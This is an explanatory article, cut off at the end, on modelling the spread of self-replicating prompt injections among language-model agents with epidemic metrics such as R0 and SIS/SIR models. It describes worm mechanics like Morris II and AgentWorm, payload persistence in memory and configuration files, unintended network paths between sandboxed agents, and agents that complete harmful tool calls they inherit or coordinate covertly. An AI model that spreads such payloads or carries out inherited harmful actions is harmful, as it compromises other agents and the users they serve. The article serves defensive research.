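# Epidemic metrics for the spread of compromise among networked AI agents

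## How compromise passes between AI agents, and how epidemics are modelled

Epidemic metrics come from the study of infectious disease and describe how far and how fast something spreads through a population. Security researchers now apply them to AI agents, because an agent that reads other agents' messages and files can pick up a malicious instruction and pass it on. Three metrics matter most here. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects when all the others are susceptible. The final outbreak size is the fraction of agents infected at least once by the end of an outbreak. The time to saturation is the first round at which the infected fraction reaches a stated level, such as 90%. Using any of these metrics requires knowing what passes between agents and having a model of how individual transmissions add up to an outbreak.

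### What travels between agents

A language-model agent is software built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The software gives the model tools (sending email, running code, editing files), a memory that persists between sessions, and incoming content such as web pages, documents and messages from other agents. Before each step, the software combines instructions, memory and incoming content into a single text called the context, and the model's output determines the agent's next action. So anyone who can get text into the context has some influence over what the agent does.

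A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which David C describes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that traces the term to 2022. Developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two, but current models enforce no such boundary. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the model directly but plants instructions where the agent will later retrieve them. Many attacks combine injection with a jailbreak, using the injection to get the text treated as an instruction and the jailbreak to get past the refusal.

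The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully mitigate this class of vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

An injection can cause an epidemic only if its text replicates itself, meaning that the compromised agent's output contains the text that compromised it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, write this as a property of the model $G$. If the replicating text $x$ appears between ordinary passages $w$ and $y$, then the output $G(w \| x \| y)$ includes both $x$ and the attacker's harmful content. Below, "payload" means both the replicating text and the harmful content, although security writers often use it for the harmful part alone.

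Email assistants give the simplest example of a full cycle. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they store incoming mail in a database and add relevant messages to the model's context when drafting a reply. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Ben Nassi, one of the three authors, describing how an attack spreads through such assistants. A message carrying the payload arrives and the assistant stores it. Nothing happens until a later query causes the assistant to retrieve that message. The model then processes the payload as an instruction and reproduces it in the reply, perhaps with private data from the context. The reply goes to a new correspondent, whose assistant stores it in turn. Nobody has to click on anything, but the attack spreads only if the recipient's assistant automatically stores, retrieves and processes mail.

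*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested how much the copying step matters in chains of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It compared a self-replicating payload with one that told the first agent to pass on only a single instruction. When each agent could see only part of the message history, the non-replicating payload struggled to get past the second agent, while the self-replicating one continued down the chain. Even so, the self-replicating payload stopped spreading if a single agent failed to take it up.

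*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread between agents through ordinary conversation rather than verbatim copying. In one set-up, six agents share a coding project, and one of them starts with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its context) that promotes a cause. That agent can only send direct messages. Other agents sometimes adopt the cause, message others about it and write it into their own memory files, which lets it survive a context reset. The paper concludes that the risk is real but currently limited. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, frontier models were mostly less susceptible, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

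### Morris II and the older computer viruses

In March 2024, Cohen and colleagues presented Morris II, an email worm named after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988, as the first worm aimed at networks of generative-AI applications. It usually gets the credit for starting this line of research, but a year earlier Greshake and colleagues had built a mock email client in which a compromised model looked up the user's address book and forwarded the injection to other models. Cohen and colleagues added a detailed evaluation that tested three models, used text and images as carriers, and measured replication and spread.

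The work also describes two versions of the infection that differ in timing. In the RAG version, the infection lies dormant until a later email triggers retrieval. In the second, the model's output steers the application into forwarding the message immediately. The two epidemic curves would look quite different even if each infected assistant infected the same number of others.

All of this happened in a laboratory, with virtual machines on the authors' laptops and an email application they had written themselves. A revision of January 2025 used a larger test. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it drew on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and in one configuration roughly one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. That is evidence of feasibility, and no such worm was observed on public email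 systems. Later demonstrations moved to other kinds of agent: *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one called AgentHopper that spreads between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. (The "AI worm" of Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, is a different thing, since it uses a language model to break into machines through their software vulnerabilities and passes no payload from one agent to another.)

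In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published epidemic models of computer viruses on directed graphs, in which a link runs from each computer to any other it can infect. White, Kephart and Chess summarised the approach in *Computer Viruses* (1995). A computer is either infected or not. Each day, an infected computer has some probability of infecting another, mostly through shared floppy disks, and some probability of being found and cleaned, after which it can be infected again. If the first probability exceeds the second, the virus may spread until the number of infected computers levels off. Otherwise it dies out.

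IBM's group had six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs, a kind of data that researchers on AI agents still lack. Fewer than 10% of the known DOS viruses had appeared in a real incident, and *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributed this partly to many viruses falling below the threshold for spread. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the group explained by people mostly swapping disks within small circles. An epidemic model that assumes everyone mixes with everyone would have greatly overpredicted the spread, and models of AI agents could make the same error.

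### The two standard models

The model White and colleagues described is called SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) because a recovered machine becomes susceptible again. In the other standard model, SIR (susceptible–infected–recovered), recovery brings permanent immunity.

Suppose there are $N$ agents, of which $S_t$ are susceptible and $I_t$ are infected at the start of round $t$. In each round, each agent's output reaches $c$ other agents chosen at random, called its contacts. If the sender is infected and the reader is susceptible, the reader becomes infected with adoption probability $q$. An infected agent stops being infected with recovery probability $g$ per round, through correction, forgetting or a reset.

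The $I_t$ infected agents make $cI_t$ contacts between them. A fraction $S_t/N$ of those contacts falls on susceptible agents, and a fraction $q$ of these succeeds. (Strictly the denominator should be $N-1$, as agents do not contact themselves.) The expected number of new infections is therefore

$$n_t = c\,q\,I_t\,\frac{S_t}{N}.$$

In the SIS model the update from one round to the next is

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + n_t - g I_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t - n_t + g I_t.$$

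In the SIR model, recovered agents go into a separate group. Textbooks call it R, but that letter is needed for the reproduction number, so let it be $Z_t$:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + n_t - g I_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t - n_t, \qquad Z_{t+1} = Z_t + g I_t.$$

For example, with 100 agents, one seed, $c = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$, the seed makes two contacts in the first round. 99% of contacts fall on susceptible agents, and half of those succeed, so $n_0 = 2 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.99 = 0.99$. On average, 0.25 agents recover, which leaves $1 + 0.99 - 0.25 = 1.74$ infected in both models. In the second round of SIS, $n_1 = 1.74 \times 0.9826 = 1.71$ and 0.44 recover, which gives 3.01. In the third, 2.92 new infections and 0.75 recoveries bring the total to 5.18. The SIR calculation follows the same steps, except that recovered agents do not become susceptible again.

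| After round | SIS: susceptible | SIS: infected | SIR: susceptible | SIR: infected | SIR: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 98.26 | 1.74 | 98.01 | 1.74 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 96.99 | 3.01 | 96.30 | 3.01 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 94.82 | 5.18 | 93.41 | 5.16 | 1.44 |

After three rounds the infected counts are nearly identical, so a short experiment cannot tell which model a population of agents follows. The long run is another matter. In SIR the infected count rises, runs short of susceptible agents and falls to zero. In SIS it settles where new infections balance recoveries. Setting $n_t = gI_t$ gives

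$$I^* = N\left(1 - \frac{g}{cq}\right),$$

which is 75 agents in the example.

The formula for $n_t$ counts an agent twice if two infected agents successfully reach it in the same round. This hardly matters when there are few infections, but later in an outbreak, or with a large $c$, the formula can predict more new infections than there are susceptible agents. A safer version is $n_t = S_t\left[1 - (1 - cq/N)^{I_t}\right]$, where the bracket is the probability that at least one infected agent infects a given susceptible agent.

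The best model for AI agents depends on what happens to them after they recover. An agent that merely loses the payload from its context can pick it up again at the next contact, as in the SIS model. If an operator adds an effective warning to the system prompt, the SIR model fits better. Some agents don't fit either model very well. For example, Greshake and colleagues reset a compromised agent, which behaved normally until it read its own stored notes and became compromised again without any new contact.

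*AgentWorm* (2026) applies SIS to a self-propagating attack on language-model agents and shows how much the results can depend on the recovery rate $g$. With five contacts per cycle and an assumed 5% of infections cleared in each, the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate is between 21 and 32. The equilibrium formula then gives a long-run infection level of 95 to 97% of agents. The paper also considers a population in which operators clean half of all infected agents every cycle, for which the formula gives about 36 to 58% at the same infection rates. Both recovery rates are assumptions, so the long-run estimates depend on a guess about how attentive the operators are.

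The equations also leave out chance. The table can show 0.99 of an agent being infected because its figures are approximate averages over many possible runs. In the example, the seed's first two contacts both decline the payload with probability $0.5 \times 0.5$, and the seed recovers in the same round with probability 0.25, so about one run in sixteen ends in the first round with no new infections. *AgentWorm* states that any reproduction number above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. That holds for the equations, but White and colleagues had already noted that a virus above the threshold may die out before it spreads much.

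### Simulating a population before it goes live

A simulator of an agent population is a program that plays out these rounds. It selects which agents meet, passes content between them, updates their memories and logs which agents become infected and when. The simpler kind replaces each agent with a random draw using $q$ and $g$, and can run thousands of times in seconds. The other kind takes more compute because it calls a real language model for every agent, so adoption depends on the model's behaviour rather than on an assumed value.

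Lee and Tiwari built one of the second kind, a small town of 10 to 50 agents that talk in random pairs, with four exchanges per turn and one compromised agent at the start. Each agent retrieves its three highest-scoring memories when it speaks. When the payload also raised the importance score that the memory system assigned to it, the infection grew almost exponentially and then slowed as it ran out of agents to infect, much as the equations predict. With the same town, model and single initial infection but no raised score, the number of infected agents quickly dropped to zero.

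Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed that. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, ran agents through 20 scenarios, first on normal tasks and then with an unsafe, half-finished course of action inserted into the context as if it were work already under way. The agents carried out prohibited actions in 0 to 5% of the normal runs and in 40 to 95% of the runs with the inserted action. An agent can pass an ordinary safety test and still have a high $q$. The experiment measured only adoption, since no agent passed anything on to another.

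Designers also cannot always determine $c$ from their own diagrams. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate instances of a common coding-agent environment and found that one could read data from the other over a default network connection. They were looking for such paths because of the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to an independent investigation they cite, about 1,200 agents participated in the message board and about 700 in the attack. How the agents first converged on the board remains unclear, and Wu and colleagues say that common inputs or independent discovery could explain it as well as contagion could.

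An outbreak in a simulator uses some computing time, and the operator can reset everything and try again. But there are far too many combinations of network, memory setting, model and seed to try by hand, and the dangerous ones may be rare. A search algorithm therefore varies the conditions and keeps those that move the failure objective, a number computed from the run, towards values that indicate a large outbreak.

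## What counts as an infected agent

A search for large outbreaks needs a count of infected agents, and that count depends on the test for infection. Suppose 100 agents all read a payload. Sixty store it in memory, 30 of those also carry out the harmful action it asks for, and 20 of those 30 also copy it into messages to other agents. The same run then has three different outbreak sizes:

| Test for infection | Infected agents | Final outbreak size | Reaches 50% infected? |
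|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory contains the payload | 60 | 60% | Yes |
| The agent carried out the harmful action | 30 | 30% | No |
| The agent sent the payload to others | 20 | 20% | No |

All three figures are correct. Someone who has to clean up the memories needs the 60, while someone estimating the damage needs the 30. The time to saturation also depends on the test. If saturation is set at 50%, the run reaches it under the memory test but never under the other two.

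Whatever test for infection a study uses, it has to average the reproduction number over all the agents that meet the test, not just over the seeds. Suppose each agent that passes the payload on reaches three others, and on average 60% of those store it and 20% pass it on. A researcher who releases one seed and counts how many of its readers store the payload will find $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ on average, which looks like a growing outbreak. But only a third of the agents that store the payload ever pass it on, so the average storing agent causes $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.8 = 0.6$ further cases and the outbreak dies out. Counting only agents that pass the payload on gives the same answer, $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The figure of 1.8 is misleading because it includes only cases caused by the seed, which was certain to pass the payload on.

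### Five events and the records they need

An agent can go through five separate events between reading a payload and infecting another agent, and each event needs its own kind of record.

| Event | What happens | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The payload enters the agent's context | The full text of the context, with the source and version of each item in it |
| Storage | The payload stays in a memory or file that the agent will read again | Copies of memory and files before and after each session |
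| Action | The agent does what the payload asks | Every tool call with its arguments and result, kept where the agent cannot alter it |
| Passing on | The agent's output contains the payload | The full text of every outgoing message and file |
| Further infection | Another agent takes up the payload from that output | The records above for both agents, plus which agent read which output and when |

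An agent can store a payload before its model reads it, as the email assistants in the Morris II experiments did by automatically storing incoming mail. An agent can also pass on a payload directly from its context without storing it.

Without a record of exposure, a resistant agent looks the same as one that never met the payload. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that cannot message each other but read and write documents that their users exchange. In the runs with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 38% of assistants ended up with the attacker's goal in memory. Clean assistants running that model took up the goal in 69% of the cases where they read a document carrying it. The overall share was lower because they didn't read such documents very often. Across the four models tested, between 18% and 55% of the documents that clean assistants read carried the payload.

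An assistant can also store the attacker's goal without passing it on. Some assistants kept the goal but lost the instructions for spreading it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, 98% kept the goal and 71% kept both. When infected assistants wrote new documents, they reproduced the goal in 69% of them and the spreading instruction word for word in 55%.

Further infection is the hardest event to establish because it requires a causal link between two agents. As with the Hugging Face message board, common inputs or independent discovery could look like such a link. Wu and colleagues recommend tracking what content each session read and what it then wrote or did.

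Even that fails if the log covers only the channels that the designers intended. Wu and colleagues audited 14 deployments, drawn from 15 public code repositories, that run evaluations of AI agents. Such evaluations often run many agents in parallel, each supposedly working alone. The open network connection they found between two coding-agent environments came from this audit. They placed three freshly generated markers in one environment and read all three from the other, and switching off the receiver's network closed the path. Other deployments varied:

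- Harbor, another system for running agents, gives each session its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed there.
- The scoring stage of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, reuses one workspace for repeated attempts at a task, so one attempt could overwrite another's files.
- WebArena, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, gives agents separate browser sessions but the same applications and accounts. One run could leave text there for a later run to read, although scheduling rules make interference less likely.
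- Inspect, an evaluation framework, disables networking in the sandboxes it generates.

The audit establishes that paths exist, but not whether agents would find them, because the researchers supplied the network address themselves and ran no language model in these probes. If a payload did travel along such a path, the agent it infected would have no recorded exposure. An analyst would probably count that agent as a new seed, and so would overestimate the number of seeds and underestimate the reproduction number.

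### Three tests and their errors

The strictest test in use is an exact match. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that chat in pairs and show each other pictures. A manipulated image in one agent's album was meant to make every agent that saw it produce a particular harmful sentence. An agent counted as infected only if its question or answer matched that sentence exactly. This test takes little computation, gives the same result every time and very rarely flags a clean agent.

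However, it misses some infected agents. When Gu and colleagues used a weaker manipulation of the image, agents kept producing harmful text even in some outbreaks that seemed to stall or collapse. The transcripts showed that these agents had swapped a few words of the target sentence or added an irrelevant question about the colour of the sky. The image also kept passing between agents at a high rate, so some agents were carrying it without showing symptoms.

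The researchers rescored three of these runs with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the wording of two texts overlaps. By round 31, the agents' outputs averaged 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63 against the target, and an automatic toxicity rating gave similar results. After recounting every output above 0.5 as harmful, the researchers concluded that their main experiments had underestimated the spread. That seems right for these runs, but the looser rule could also wrongly count an agent that quoted the sentence in order to reject it.

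An AI judge is a second language model that reads an agent's text and decides whether the agent is infected. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it is hard to decide which text it should read. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a judge score each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3 and counted only a 3 as infected. They considered judging the whole transcript or questioning the agents afterwards, but found these methods noisy.

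Checking memory files can also miss infections. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 never wrote to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited capability. The test therefore counted it as uninfected, regardless of what it had said to the other agents. The test may also find more stored payloads than the same agents would leave in ordinary use, because the researchers warned them that their context was about to disappear and gave them a last turn to write something down.

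A judge also needs a rule for payloads that change as they spread. In a second set of experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas down a chain of agents. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original idea was gone. They tested for the original idea separately, using questions designed to bring it out. In some chains the idea faded while the infection rate held up. A judge looking only for the original idea would have reported that the outbreak was dying while the agents were still infecting each other with something else.

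*Share-Borne AI Virus* used a judge that accepts paraphrases to label every memory snapshot and every document that an assistant wrote. A manual audit found no errors in the labels, but the task may have been easy, because the injected text was distinctive enough for a generic classifier to separate infected memories from benign ones perfectly. Harmless memories that look like instructions are harder to classify. An off-the-shelf classifier tested as a defence caught every infected memory but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones of this kind.

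The effect of a judge's errors depends on the size of the outbreak. If a judge finds 90% of the 60 agents that stored the payload in the earlier example and wrongly flags 5% of the other 40, it reports $54 + 2 = 56$ infected agents, which is close enough for most purposes. If no agent had stored the payload, the same judge would still report five infected agents. A search for rare outbreaks could waste a lot of effort on such runs.

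Repeated testing makes false alarms worse, because a single one adds an agent to the final outbreak size for good. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a clean agent with probability 1% per round, independently each time. After 30 rounds, it will have flagged a clean agent at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$. An outbreak that never happened would then appear to have reached about a quarter of the population. Prevalence, which counts only the agents infected at a given moment, would stay near 1%. (An exact-match test has the opposite problem, and there repetition helps, since an infected agent has to produce the exact sentence only once to enter the cumulative count.)

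The remaining approach is to classify agents by what they do rather than what they write. A service outside the agents' control keeps a protected record of executed actions, and an agent counts as infected if the record contains a prohibited one. Paraphrase is no longer a problem, and an agent that falsely claims to have done something harmful doesn't count. But the test misses agents that store or pass on the payload without acting on it, as well as agents that try to act and fail. It also covers only the actions its designers thought to prohibit.

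### RogueHandoff-20

Wu and colleagues at Tencent built the RogueHandoff-20 benchmark for the experiment on half-finished unsafe work described earlier. The benchmark's protected record is a ledger that the tested agent cannot edit or erase.

Each of the 20 scenarios gives an agent a technical or administrative job, such as releasing software, handling a customer refund or preserving legal evidence. The agent has four tools. Two inspection tools reveal the object in question and the fact that makes the harmful action impermissible. A third tool commits the violation, and the fourth completes the job safely. Wu and colleagues count harm only if the agent calls the harmful tool on the exact target and the service registers a violation. They record dry runs and calls on the wrong target as attempts.

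Every model faces each scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, it receives a legitimate task. In the direct condition, it receives a request for the harmful action. In the inherited condition, it receives a trajectory, which is a record of earlier work on the same harmful request. The trajectory stops at a harmful tool call that has not yet run, and the only new message is "Continue". A modified version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals produced the trajectories in advance, so all the models inherited the same ones. The ledger attributes a call to the tested model only if the model makes it after taking over.

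The main results cover four models, under the names that their providers gave:

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The researchers had to write out the pending tool call as ordinary text for two further models, and they report these results separately. For a second DeepSeek version, harm rose from 60% after a direct request to 100% after an inherited trajectory. For a model that a third party offered as GPT-5.5, it rose from 21% to 53%, with a few episodes missing because the provider blocked them.

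So a model's refusal of a harmful request is a poor predictor of whether it will finish someone else's harmful work. The evidence for this is much stronger for deepseek-v4-flash than for Qwen3.8-27B. With deepseek-v4-flash, nine scenarios went from harmless under the direct request to harmful under the inherited trajectory, and none changed in the other direction. With Qwen3.8-27B, two scenarios changed in one direction and one in the other, which could easily be chance. Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition. Even zero harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so we can't use the normal condition to estimate how often seeds arise spontaneously in a large deployment.

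A follow-up experiment shows that an agent can look resistant when it is judged only by its actions. Wu and colleagues cut the inherited trajectories to roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of their text. Over 60 such episodes, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm, but it also completed no task safely. Of those episodes, 22 timed out and 38 ended unresolved. The same model caused harm in 85% of scenarios when it inherited the full trajectory.

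The other model in this experiment, glm-5.3-flash-ioa, caused harm in 6 of its 60 episodes, all among the 22 in which the cut left a complete tool call at the end. This suggests that a complete tool call influences a model more than a long stretch of unfinished reasoning does, although the experiment did not vary the two independently.

Wu and colleagues say that the 40–95% captures only part of the adoption probability $q$. In their model, an exposed agent becomes infected when it writes a harmful continuation or carries one out, but the ledger detects only those carried out. An agent that described the unsafe plan in a message to another agent and then stopped would count as harmless, though it could well infect the recipient. Missing such cases makes the benchmark underestimate adoption. The benchmark could also overestimate adoption, because it presents the inherited trajectory as the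 agent's own earlier work, and a message from another agent might have less authority. Nobody has yet tested how closely the synthetic trajectories resemble what agents really send each other.

It is even harder to get a reproduction number from the benchmark, because that number depends on how many agents an infected agent contacts before it recovers and whether those agents pass the unsafe plan on. The benchmark measured neither. Even if the 55% for glm-5.3-ioa equals $q$ and every infected agent hands its work on, the same result is consistent with an outbreak that dies out or one that grows. An infected agent that hands over to one other agent before someone corrects it causes 0.55 new infections on average, so the outbreak dies out, but with two handovers it causes 1.1 and the outbreak can grow. Wu and colleagues leave the contact and recovery rates to future experiments on whole populations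 of agents.

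## The reproduction number and how to calculate it

The earlier example assumed that each infected agent makes two handovers, which is why a 55% adoption probability produced a growing outbreak. In a running system, the number of handovers depends on how often an agent communicates and how long it stays infected.

*On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) specifies that R0 counts the cases a typical infected individual causes over its whole infectious period. If all agents are alike, every infected agent is typical, and R0 can be calculated from the contacts per round $c$, the adoption probability $q$ and the recovery probability $g$.

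At the start of an outbreak, practically all of an infected agent's $c$ contacts reach susceptible agents, so it causes $cq$ infections per round. It is infectious in its first round for certain, in its second with probability $1-g$, in its third with probability $(1-g)^2$, and so on. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R_0 = cq\left[1 + (1-g) + (1-g)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{cq}{g}.$$

The factor $1/g$ is the average number of rounds an infection lasts. In the earlier example, with $c = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$, an agent stays infected for four rounds on average and infects one other agent in each, so $R_0$ is 4. The long-run infected share in the SIS model is then $1 - 1/R_0$, or 75%.

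This calculation assumes that every newly infected agent has one round of contacts before anyone can clean it. If the clean-up comes first, only a fraction $1-g$ of new infections last long enough to spread, and R0 becomes $cq(1-g)/g$, or 3 in the example. Cleaning first lowers R0 by only 5% when operators clean 5% of infected agents per round, but halves it when they clean half of them.

### The threshold at 1

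The number of infected agents rises when new infections outnumber recoveries. In the round-based model that means $cqI_tS_t/N > gI_t$, or

$$R_0\,\frac{S_t}{N} > 1.$$

At the start $S_t/N$ is close to 1, so the outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. (The condition for die-out in the *Agent Smith* experiments has the same form.)

A payload with $R_0$ below 1 can still do damage. One seed infects $R_0$ agents on average, those infect $R_0^2$ more, and so on, so the expected total, including the seed, is $1/(1-R_0)$. That comes to 5 agents at an $R_0$ of 0.8 and 20 at 0.95.

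In a small population, a reproduction number of 1 is also not a sharp threshold for outbreaks. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated the spread of a false claim among 32 agents, with 500 runs for each setting. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents took up the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a reproduction number of 0.64, 19.6% with 1.2 and 58.4% with 2.4. Most runs at 1.2 therefore didn't become outbreaks, even though the reproduction number was above the threshold. Keeping R0 below 1 makes a large outbreak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

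### Why a payload has no R0 of its own

The adoption probability depends on the payload and the model that reads it. Contacts depend on the network, and recovery depends on memory settings and the people running the system. Quoting an R0 for a payload alone therefore makes little sense.

*AgentWorm* shows how much one of these factors, the attack's success rate, can vary between models. Its payload writes itself into a configuration file of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with over 40,000 active instances, so it returns at the start of every session. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and the success rates that the paper uses for individual models range from 40% to 84%. With the same contacts and recovery, changing only the model could therefore roughly double R0.

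The surrounding software also matters. With the same model, an adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, while the corresponding attack on OpenClaw, a separately developed program, succeeded in 91%. Some of the gap may come from the adaptation, which the researchers needed because Hermes scans new extensions and loads them only on demand.

An attack success rate can differ greatly from $q$ because it may measure more than transmission. *AgentWorm* counted a trial as a success only if the payload persisted, carried out its harmful action and got itself passed on. Restricting the commands that agents could run cut the success rate from 65% to zero in the four models tested. Yet the payload still persisted in 75% of trials, down from 79%, and agents still passed it on in 70%, down from 76%. Using zero as $q$ would give an R0 of zero for a worm that was spreading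 almost as well as before. Running all tools in an isolated, disposable container did stop the spread, because the payload's changes never reached the real configuration file.

A high success rate doesn't guarantee an R0 above 1. In an early version of *AgentWorm*, a payload passed down chains of agents, with one new target at each step, and 20 of 22 steps succeeded. If every infected agent has one such contact, R0 is 0.91, and chains would average ten successful steps before breaking. With two such contacts per agent, R0 would be 1.82.

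Several other quantities also get confused with R0. They differ as follows in the example with $c = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption probability | $q$ | 0.5 |
| New infections per infected agent in the first round | $cq$ | 1 |
| Growth factor per round at the start | $1 + cq - g$ | 1.75 |
| Basic reproduction number | $cq/g$ | 4 |
| Effective reproduction number when 40% are susceptible | $(cq/g) \times 0.4$ | 1.6 |

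The effective reproduction number R falls as an outbreak uses up susceptible agents. Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, calls it the replacement number. In the long run of the SIS model with $R_0 = 4$, 75% of agents are infected and only a quarter of contacts reach susceptible agents, so R is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and each infected agent replaces itself by infecting one other on average. An R of 1 in the middle of an outbreak can therefore mean that most agents are already infected.

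The rate at which seeds appear is also separate from R0. Wu and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one spontaneous seed in $M$ independent decisions as $1 - (1-p)^M$, where each decision has the same small probability $p$ of going wrong. If $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance of a seed within 5,000 decisions is 39%. Training agents to go wrong less often would make outbreaks rarer, but it would not change R0 unless it also made agents less likely to follow each other.

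### Populations with more than one model

Suppose a company runs equal numbers of agents on two models. Agents on model A adopt a payload in 40% of contacts with an infected agent, and agents on model B in 5%. Every infected agent makes four contacts before it recovers. The average adoption probability is 22.5%, which gives a reproduction number of $4 \times 0.225 = 0.9$, so the payload should die out.

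That is right if agents contact each other at random. But suppose they mostly work with agents on the same model, so that three of the four contacts stay within the type and one crosses over. An infected A agent then infects $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ A agents and $1 \times 0.05 = 0.05$ B agents. An infected B agent infects $1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ A agents and $3 \times 0.05 = 0.15$ B agents. Epidemiologists arrange these four numbers in a next-generation matrix:

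$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.05 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of infections in group $i$ caused by one infected member of group $j$, as the review *Mathematical epidemiology* explains. Here the left column belongs to an infected A agent and the right column to an infected B agent. Multiplying the matrix by the current numbers of infected A and B agents gives the expected numbers in the next generation:

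| Generation | Infected, starting from one A agent | Growth | Infected, starting from one B agent | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 1.22 |

The reproduction number is 1.22. The growth factor settles at this value after a few generations, whichever type of agent is seeded. It differs from the average number of direct infections per agent, which is 1.25 for A agents and 0.55 for B agents. A researcher who seeded only B agents and counted their direct infections would wrongly conclude that the payload was dying out, because most of the agents that B agents infect are A agents, which spread the payload much better.

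That factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some mix of infected agents produces the same mix in the next generation, multiplied by $\lambda$. For a two-by-two matrix the largest one is

$$R_0 = \frac{T + \sqrt{T^2 - 4D}}{2},$$

where $T$ is the sum of the two diagonal entries and $D$ is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. In this case $T = 1.35$ and $D = 0.18 - 0.02 = 0.16$, so R0 is 1.22.

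Diekmann and colleagues define the "typical" infected agent as an average over the mix of types that the outbreak settles into, which here is about 95% A agents and 5% B agents. They also show that the simple average works when the types of the newly infected agents don't depend on the type of the agent that infected them. In that case, R0 is the sum of the diagonal entries. Under random mixing those entries would be 0.8 and 0.1, giving the original R0 of 0.9.

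Wu and colleagues use the same matrix for agent sessions. They count sessions instead of agents because the same model can run in one compromised session and one clean session at the same time. Their entry for infections in type $b$ caused by one infected session of type $a$ is

$$K_{ba} = \frac{\lambda_{a\to b}}{\gamma_a}\,q_{a\to b}.$$

In this formula, $\lambda_{a\to b}$ is the rate at which an infected session of type $a$ passes content to sessions of type $b$, and $\gamma_a$ is the rate at which such a session stops being infected, through self-correction, quarantine or reset. The adoption probability $q_{a\to b}$ is an average over the pieces of unsafe work a session might pass on. With one type, the formula reduces to the number of handovers during an infection times $q$.

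Below the threshold, the matrix $K$ also gives the expected size of a cascade, which is the sum of the entries of $(I-K)^{-1}v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $v$ lists the number of seeds of each type. If the company cleans its agents twice as fast, every entry in $K$ halves and R0 falls from 1.22 to 0.61. A single A seed then leads to 2.6 infected agents in total, including itself, and a single B seed to 1.6. These are averages for a population so large that two infections almost never reach the same agent.

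Agents can also change type during an infection. For example, an email assistant may retrieve a dormant payload and start to spread it. *The Computation of R0 for Discrete-Time Epidemic Models with Dynamic Heterogeneity*, by de Jong, Diekmann and Heesterbeek, gives an algorithm for calculating R0 in models that advance in steps and let individuals change type at fixed intervals. This suits agents that act in rounds, but would fit less well when an unpredictable query triggers retrieval.

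### Fixed networks

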